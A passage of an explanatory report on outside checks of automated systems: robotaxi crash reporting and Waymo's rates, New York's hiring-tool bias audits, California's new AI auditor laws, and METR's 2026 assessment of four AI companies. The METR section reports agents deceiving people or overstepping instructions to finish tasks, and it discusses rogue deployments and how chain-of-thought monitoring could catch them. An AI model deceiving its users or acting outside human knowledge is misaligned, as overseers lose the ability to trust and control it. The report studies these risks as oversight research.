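Robotaxis run on software that their makers keep updating, so a safety certificate for one would become outdated, much as a chatbot's would. Their record on the road is easier to follow, though. In the United States, the companies that build and run them must report crashes to a federal regulator, which publishes most of each report. By contrast, the monitoring that EU law will require after sale leaves such data mainly with the provider. The American company Waymo also publishes how far its cars drive, so anyone can calculate its crash rate.

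### What companies must report

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), first ordered companies to report these crashes in 2021. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. It applies to about a hundred named companies and covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a human stays alert.

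A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before impact. The company must report it within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also applies if any vehicle needs a tow. Less serious crashes of automated cars go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the company's car was the only vehicle involved or struck something else. The deadline starts even if the company learns of the crash only from a news story or a lawsuit and has not verified the allegation. Late, incomplete or false reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

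NHTSA posts the crash reports every month as downloadable files. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies can ask to keep three fields confidential: the software version, the written narrative, and whether the car was operating in the conditions its designers intended. The agency withholds these fields until its chief counsel has ruled on the request. They are among the most useful fields to outsiders, who need the software version, for example, to tell whether an update made the cars safer.

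The order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive. In May 2026 NHTSA declined requests to add mileage and some form of independent verification. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. Verifying reports before companies submit them would delay them, and the agency already compares them with police reports, news coverage and complaints.

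Delay is a fair objection to verification at the time of filing, but it would not rule out later spot checks. NHTSA also says that collecting mileage would add to the burden on companies. That may be true for a carmaker whose customers own the cars, but a robotaxi operator presumably knows how far its own fleet has driven. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* quotes the agency's plan for a permanent rule that might require companies to report fleet sizes and miles travelled. According to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), that rule was still only an item on the government's agenda in July 2026.

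### From a crash count to a crash rate

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, reviewed the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 89 crashes involving Waymo vehicles that a person would probably have reported to the police, 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox. Zoox may have had fewer crashes because it drove much less, but IIHS had mileage only for Waymo, so these counts don't show which company was safest.

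The same problem arises when one company is followed over time. In a worked example on its safety data page, Waymo uses 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, over 71.1 million miles without a human driver. By March 2026 its published table listed 66 such crashes over 220.6 million miles. The count had nearly doubled, but the rate had fallen by more than a third:

- 34 ÷ 71.1 = 0.48 crashes per million miles
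- 66 ÷ 220.6 = 0.30 crashes per million miles

Some of that fall may come from a change in where the cars drive, since Waymo was expanding into new cities. Some may also be due to chance. If crashes occur independently, a count of 66 is compatible with an underlying rate of about 0.23 to 0.38 per million miles, at the 95% confidence level.

Nobody outside Waymo appears to have a full independent record of the 220.6 million miles, so errors are possible, but only a large one would change the overall finding. Waymo puts the human rate for airbag crashes at 1.68 per million miles. Its cars would match that rate only if they had driven just 39 million miles, or if Waymo had left about 300 airbag crashes out of its federal reports. Many of those crashes would also have produced police reports and insurance claims.

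### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo's data page compares the number of crashes on its driverless trips with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash of a given severity that involved a Waymo, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome, per million miles to March 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
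| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.06 | 1.11 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

The benchmarks come from state crash records and traffic estimates. Waymo restricts them to passenger vehicles on the kinds of road it uses, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also publishes the federal report numbers for the crashes in each category, so researchers can look up individual crashes and dispute how the company classified them.

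Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes varies by crash type. At intersections, it had 11 airbag crashes, compared with 206 expected from the benchmark. Front-to-rear collisions made up the largest group of its airbag crashes, and the reduction there was much smaller, from an expected 48 to 28.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed version of this comparison and covers 56.7 million miles up to the end of January 2025. It reports statistically significant reductions in injury crashes, airbag crashes and crashes with a suspected serious injury. At intersections, the rate of injury crashes between vehicles was 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and the rate of airbag crashes was 91% lower (76% to 98%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly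 worse than the benchmark. However, all six authors have worked at Waymo, which also supplied the mileage.

The IIHS study is the more useful check because its researchers don't work for Waymo and made their own decisions about the raw reports. They removed hundreds of redundant records, along with incidents in which the automation was off or there was no real crash. Then they judged, case by case, whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and 22% of the remaining 736 crashes met that standard. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. A simple calculation from the count of 64 gives a range of roughly 59% to 75% for this reduction, without allowing for mistakes in classifying the crashes. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

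The results vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures could be right, since the IIHS figure includes many minor collisions, but they would give residents quite different impressions of how safe the cars are.

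All of these studies examine outcomes, so they cannot show how Waymo decides that a new software version is ready for the road, or whether its staff follow that process. Checking this would require an audit of the company's safety programme, with access to internal records.

### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo's researchers chose the benchmarks in the company's own studies, and a favourable choice could make any driver look good. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this problem with a published set of rules for such comparisons, written by researchers from Waymo, IIHS and elsewhere. The checklist makes it harder for Waymo to change its methods to suit a result, but the group of experts is small, and Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, also co-wrote the checklist.

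A deeper disagreement is about which human drivers to compare with. The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as people in old cars. Waymo defends using the average because it wants to measure the effect of replacing the driving that happens now. Someone deciding whether robotaxis are as safe as a sober professional needs a different benchmark, but Waymo says that public mileage data for such drivers do not exist. Insurance claims partly fill the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than one of the comparison groups, human drivers of the newest cars.

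Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 7.25 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix, so a national average would mislead in both places. Weighting by district corrects for much of the difference between roads, but not for time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, and a taxi fleet probably does more late-night driving than the average motorist, which would make the present comparison slightly harsh on Waymo. The cities also have little snow, so the results provide almost no evidence about winter driving in Minneapolis.

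Human drivers often fail to report crashes, whereas robotaxi companies have strong reasons to report even small ones. Waymo raises its human injury benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. This national estimate may not fit Phoenix or Los Angeles, but dropping the correction would lower the benchmark from 3.91 to about 2.7, and Waymo's rate would still be 73% below that. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks have no such correction.

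The objection about deaths is harder to answer because fatal crashes are rare. American drivers have between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, they would have only two or three in 220.6 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% to 9% chance of having none over that distance, so a record without fatal crashes would be weak evidence of greater safety, and a single fatal crash would also be little evidence either way. Waymo replies that the strength of the evidence depends on the number of events and the size of the difference, and that its serious-injury figures are already sufficient, with about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 50. These figures are good evidence about serious crashes in general and make a lower death rate likely, but they do not measure the death rate itself.

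### What Cruise left out

The public record depends on companies telling the regulator what happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first public account and its first reports to NHTSA under the standing order.

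California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the company had misrepresented safety information and initially shown officials video only up to the first stop. Cruise disputed this. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

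Crash statistics would have revealed the problem slowly. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared companies in San Francisco and found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo, but Cruise had by then reported only about three-quarters of a million driverless miles to California's Public Utilities Commission. A table of rates would also have recorded the October crash as one more collision, while the video showed what the car did after it stopped. Regulators could act quickly because they had the power to demand the recording and take away the permit.

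### Waymo's recalls

A fleet with a low crash rate can still have a specific fault that needs fixing. In Austin, the school district documented 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed school buses, once while a student was crossing the street. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 and said it had already updated their software. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations it was examining came after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also reports Waymo's response that it has received no citations since March.

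Passing a school bus without hitting anyone is not a crash, so these events do not belong in the federal crash data or in Waymo's crash rates. In May, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, again because of the reporting burden. In this case, a school district kept its own record of the events.

Waymo's cars have also had problems on freeways, which its published benchmarks don't cover. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026 after at least 13 incidents in which they drove into closed construction zones. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after a series of construction-zone incidents, and Waymo halted freeway driving nationwide. It filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, where Waymo reports no collisions and is still working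 on a remedy. The other concerns officers directing traffic by hand and followed a collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Federal investigators are still examining a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

### What general-purpose models lack

Miles are an imperfect measure of exposure, but everyone counts them the same way, and researchers can adjust for the kind of road. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used California mileage to convert a public list of driverless-car incidents into a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The two datasets matched poorly, because the incidents came from several places and the miles only from California. The number of incidents rose slightly over time while the rate fell, though neither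 trend was statistically significant.

For a general-purpose model, it is unclear what unit should replace the mile. A developer could count users, conversations, words generated or hours of work by AI agents, but each would give a different trend, and none would correspond well to danger. A billion requests for recipes would make the rate of harm per conversation look tiny without making the model's answers to the few people asking about pathogens any safer. An outsider could correct for this only by knowing how many requests were dangerous, and the developer holds the logs that would show this.

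The harm is also difficult to count. A car records whether its airbag deployed, but someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may never connect the advice with a later illness, and hackers have no reason to disclose which model wrote their code. The worst harms, such as an engineered pandemic, need to be prevented before there are enough of them to calculate a rate. Crash-style statistics might still work for narrower uses, such as checking prescriptions, where a hospital can count both the errors and the prescriptions checked.

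## Audit laws in New York City and California

Employers that use hiring software know how many people applied for a job, how many of them the software put forward, and often the applicants' sex and race. New York City based its audit law, Local Law 144, on those counts. The city council passed the law in 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. California has since written rules for AI auditors, but they do not require any company to hire one.

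### New York's yearly bias audit

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor cannot have helped build, sell or use the tool, or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

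The EU will let the vendor of the same tool assess it alone, but that assessment is far broader than the New York audit, which can consist of little more than one statistic, the impact ratio. This is the rate at which the tool selects members of a group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the tool puts forward 150 of the men and 80 of the women:

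- Men: 150 ÷ 500 = 30%
- Women: 80 ÷ 400 = 20%
- Impact ratio for women: 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67

This tool would fail the four-fifths rule because its ratio of 0.67 is below 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could post the figure and keep using the tool, though the employer might face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

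The auditor must also calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race, such as Black women, and these groups can be very small. If a group has ten applicants and the tool selects two, the group's ratio against the 30% benchmark is 0.67. One more selection would raise it to 1.0. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

New York City's rules let employers that buy the same tool share an audit that pools several employers' records, as long as each employer relying on the result has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose the tool selects 600 of 2,000 men and 600 of 2,000 women at a large company, and 60 of 200 men and 20 of 200 women at a small one. The impact ratio for women is 0.33 at the small company but 0.94 in the pooled data, and both companies can post the pooled figure.

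### What 391 employers posted

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The study could not establish from these figures that any employer without a posted audit had broken the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly: the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters read the score alongside a CV can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it need not tell anyone. A missing audit might therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, has one it considers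 exempt, or is violating the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Such exemptions will be easier to trace under the EU's rules, because providers must record and register them.

Nearly all the audits that employers did post reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most of the tools may have been fair by this measure. Another possibility is that employers that got bad results stopped using the tool, which would count as a success for the law, or kept it and decided that it was exempt. Readers cannot distinguish between these explanations using the published audits, so the audits are poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

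### What the city's enforcers missed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relied mainly on complaints for enforcement and had received two. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% went to the wrong place.

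The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They could not confirm these violations, partly because of the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. The gap is too large for that uncertainty alone to explain, since both teams were applying the same law to the same companies.

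Complaints are a weak basis for enforcing this kind of law because rejected applicants may not know that software was involved. Most employers do not post the notice that should tell them.

### Is it audit-washing?

Goodman and Trehu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) warns that a poorly specified audit can help legitimise a harmful system. New York City's law is open to this charge because the required audit doesn't cover age or disability, or test whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1.0 in a large sample, and its vendor could truthfully advertise it as independently audited for bias.

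The published summary offers some protection against audit-washing because it must give the number of applicants and the selection or scoring rate for each group, and the source of the data. A reader can recompute the ratio and see that the audit measures nothing else. An AI company's statement that outside experts reviewed its model usually gives readers less information. But with only 18 audits among 391 employers, the absence of audits has probably done more damage in New York than audit-washing.

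Public-interest groups expected problems with New York City's law before enforcement began. Alexandra Givens, president of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told *The New York Times* in 2023 that officials had watered down what could have been a landmark law. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, objected that independent AI audits were not feasible because the profession lacked standards and oversight bodies. Employers could choose their own auditors, and the field had no agreed qualifications. California's new laws attempt to set some qualifications for auditors.

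### What SB 53 already requires

California began by requiring AI developers to disclose how they manage risk. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its strictest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a report that describes, among other things, how much third-party evaluators helped assess those risks, though a company can comply by reporting that it used no such evaluators.

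California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also lets members of the public report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers, and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties (Governor of California, 2025). Reports on incidents, and on catastrophic risks from models that a company uses internally, are exempt from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature's digest, so the public cannot read them, although state officials can question a developer about them.

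An earlier version would also have required yearly independent audits, with the findings sent to the attorney general. Legislators dropped that requirement to reduce opposition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later analysis, *SB 813* (2026), records that bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots lost their audit requirements in the same way. As of July 2026, California had not enacted any bill requiring an independent audit of an AI system.

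The committee found a possible reason in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and others. The groups wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no standard procedures and no one to discipline bad auditors. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who could audit and how. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws meant to fill this gap, AB 1405 and SB 813.

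### Registration for all, recognition for some

AB 1405 creates the mandatory tier. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The statute's text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* requires auditors to list the laws they audit under, the professional standards they apply, and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The agency will publish this information with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. Registered auditors must assign competent people to each job, but the law does not require auditors to pass a test to register.

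An audit is covered if it examines controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". A check of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would appear to qualify. A laboratory's test of whether a model can help build a virus may well fall outside the definition if it does not judge compliance with any law. Much of the safety testing that outside evaluators do now could therefore continue without registration.

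SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs), auditors that the agency has recognised for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* reproduces, requires applicants to submit their qualifications and proposed tests and methods. The agency must consider their technical staff, how they handle conflicts of interest, and whether they are free from the assessed company's control. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its recognition for reasons such as misleading audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

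The state will publish criteria for choosing verifiers, but SB 813 does not direct it to decide how safe a model must be. Summer drafts of the bill would have created a commission to write both minimum and advanced standards for AI systems. Under the final law, verifiers propose their own tests, so the methods can change as quickly as the models do. But verifiers could also compete for clients by offering easier tests, and the agency's scrutiny of applicants is the only safeguard against this.

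### Rules on independence

A registered auditor may not take on a client if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, and it may not audit its own work. It may not assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the client, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit.

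Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, a waiting period similar to those Brundage and colleagues recommend. Under the final law, an auditor could start negotiating for a job with the client days after finishing a report. This could give an auditor who hopes to work for the client a reason to be lenient, even if the client has made no offer.

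Both laws allow companies to pay their own auditors. SB 813 lets IVOs charge the companies they assess at market rates but forbids any fee that depends on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but auditors still have a reason to please their clients, because a client that dislikes a report can hire someone else the next year. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, said auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports the remark.

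AB 1405 treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules as meeting its requirements on independence and reporting, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. The agency may investigate other auditors, remove them from the registry after giving them a chance to correct or contest the problem, and refer them to the attorney general. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditing firm may not retaliate against an employee who does so.

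### Who gets the report

AB 1405 asks for a fairly informative report. It must set out:

- the scope and aims of the audit
- the results, with enough documentation to show what they rest on
- suggested remedies for each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the company followed its own internal safety protocols
- anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in access or evidence
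- a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law

The requirement to describe gaps is especially useful. If an auditor could only send questions to a model, and this materially limited the audit, the auditor would have to disclose it, and readers could give the conclusion less weight. However, the report goes to the company that commissioned it, and neither law requires the company or the auditor to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator or court might obtain the report later.

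IVOs must also report each year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after recognition. These reports cover the IVO's methods, governance and funding changes, but need not include its findings about any company. An IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must keep the original for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material it removed and why. SB 53 already places a similar duty on frontier developers that redact the safety documents they publish.

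Audits may also affect lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A law firm's guide to both laws, published on Mondaq, says the meaning of this phrase is unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour. The wording would also let an injured person cite an audit that found a fault the company never fixed. This may discourage some companies from commissioning an audit, or lead them to choose a narrow scope.

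The bill's first version was far more favorable to developers. As CalMatters' *SB 813* shows, the developer of a certified model would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless an injured person rebutted that presumption. Because developers would have paid the private certifiers, the presumption would have made audit-washing valuable. Removing it was probably the bill's most important improvement.

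### The executive order and the November proposals

On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which moves some of the deadlines earlier. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports the new dates.

| Step | Date in the statute | Date under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes requirements and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
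| Agency sets up the auditor registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Unregistered covered audits become illegal | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

In the order, Newsom also asked state officials and four outside experts to consider stronger measures, such as placing IVOs inside frontier companies and requiring an emergency shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch". The order did not impose any of these measures, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) points out. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required a shutdown mechanism and yearly independent audits of the largest models.

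The resulting report, published in November, recommends much of what legislators had removed from earlier bills. The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Verifiers would need a licence, which the state could revoke. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would also have to give regulators unredacted findings, so the client would no longer be the only one to see the results. The panel wants California to consider assigning auditors to companies, which would address the pressure that Saurous described.

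None of these recommendations is binding, and they need legislation to take effect. They have political momentum because they came out in the same week that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Lawmakers return on 7 December, and *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly after taking office in January.

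### The objection to fifty sets of rules

TechNet opposed SB 813, arguing that AI companies operate across borders and that each state's idea of best practice would add to a patchwork of possibly incompatible rules. It cited a proposal in Ohio for verification organisations and a pilot programme in Connecticut. LegiList's *HB 797* lists Virginia's bill on independent verification organisations as enacted in April 2026, five months before California's.

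The final text of SB 813 partly answers the objection. It directs the agency to align its criteria with existing auditing standards where practicable, and to accept audits that companies commissioned to meet substantially similar requirements. The objection about cost is also weak for now, because a developer that finds California's scheme burdensome can decline to take part. The objection would be stronger if the November proposals became law and two states required conflicting tests of the same model.

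The Chamber of Commerce also objected that the planned commission's seven members could not have the expertise to write standards for everything from medicine to transport. Supporters such as the Alliance for Secure AI replied that the commission would draw on independent experts and that a standing body could update standards faster than the legislature could amend a statute. Lawmakers then dropped the commission and gave the work to the agency, with working groups to advise it.

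This solved one problem but somewhat weakened public representation. Encode, an advocacy group, had asked for the legislature to appoint some of the commission's members so that the governor would not control it, and the bill's author agreed. The draft reserved seats for civil society and workers. Under the final law, the working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, while the agency only has to consult consumer and labour groups "as appropriate".

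### Illinois and Congress

Unlike California, Illinois requires major frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The bill the legislature passed in May applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Auditors would get all the materials they reasonably need and report important departures from the law's requirements. State officials could read the full reports, and the companies would have to publish summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, so not all of the largest developers regard mandatory audits as unworkable. California's frontier companies will presumably have to comply if they do business in Illinois.

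U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verification organisation twice a year and give it unredacted records. The verifier would send its results to a federal centre, which could refer problems to the attorney general but would publish only aggregate findings. Anthropic proposed a framework that month under which evaluators would publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report, including whether its redactions were appropriate. The public would learn more about each company under Anthropic's framework, but the federal draft gives the government a clearer role in acting on bad results. Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, has become law.

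New York City could make Local Law 144 more effective by enforcing it better, without amending it. When the comptroller's staff rechecked companies that the city had already reviewed, they found many more potential violations. However, only a change in the rules would stop employers from quietly exempting themselves. Better enforcement cannot do the same for California's two laws, because neither requires developers to commission an audit. Auditors there will have to pay for registration and meet detailed standards without knowing whether anyone will need their services. Unless the legislature requires audits, the companies most likely to hire auditors are those that expect a good result.

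## METR's 2026 assessment of four AI companies

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) assess how they use AI internally, though no law required them to allow an outside assessment. METR studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot and describes the four companies from 16 February to 16 March.

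### Assessing the company instead of the launch

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. The companies also answered a questionnaire and supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR added results from its own tests and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which unpublished facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which appeared on 19 May.

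Most safety assessments come with a product launch. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both call for reports when a new model reaches the market. By then, the developer's staff may have used the model for months, and a model that the company never sells may get no such report. For risks from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers and users did not intend, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) therefore describes periodic assessment of a whole company as much more promising than assessing one model on its release.

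A schedule doesn't keep the findings current, though. METR published its report in May, nine weeks after the assessment window ended, so the report described the models of March. METR expected the risk to grow substantially within months.

METR had unusual access for an outside evaluator, but it had to take many of the companies' answers on trust. On the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed, the assessment looks closest to AAL-1, the lowest level of assurance, although METR examined more of each company than that level usually involves.

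### Means, motive and opportunity

METR asked whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

"Means" covers the harmful actions that agents were able to take. METR drew on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, including one to work out how to mimic sunlight. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

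Motive covers whether agents might attempt such actions. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The evidence came from system cards, incidents that companies reported privately, and cheating in METR's own tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents. A company that monitors its agents closely and reports what it finds will add more incidents to that total, so the total can't show which company's agents behave worst.

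Opportunity covers whether an attempt would succeed against the company's safeguards. METR's main argument is that a complicated plot would leave text for a monitor to read, because, according to information from the companies, none of their most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. Monitoring had already caught many instances of harmful behaviour. The argument rests partly on what the models cannot do, so it is weakened less if a model behaves well only when someone is watching. But it depends on the companies having described their models and training accurately.

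METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

### What the companies could leave out

The four companies had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but also says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

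Any company could have left the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its unpublished information. If six companies had joined and two had left after reading their private reports, the public would have seen a report on four companies with no sign that two were missing. The companies with the worst private reports would have had the strongest reason to leave. Even if none left, the option gave every participant some leverage over METR, which needed them to stay.

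The companies could also redact or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. Some supporting details were removed without any note. METR set what it calls a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, to preserve its working relationships with the companies.

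METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Any careful author would drop a claim that might be wrong, but the relevance test is more worrying, because a fact with little bearing on rogue deployments might still matter to a regulator or an investor. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, so no company had to explain in public why its safeguards were worse than a competitor's.

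Money doesn't explain this caution, because METR runs on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take gifts from employees of frontier developers. In August, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had received commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months. The companies give it large amounts of free model use, but they have more power over METR through access, because it can't assess an internal model that a company declines to show it.

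METR does contradict the companies in public. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered, among other risks, AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can follow such disagreements more easily when the company has published the disputed claim. The May report dealt mostly with facts that only METR and the companies had seen.

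In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but says they shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence would let the public tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. The May redactions make this harder, even if METR is right that they didn't change its conclusions.

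### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

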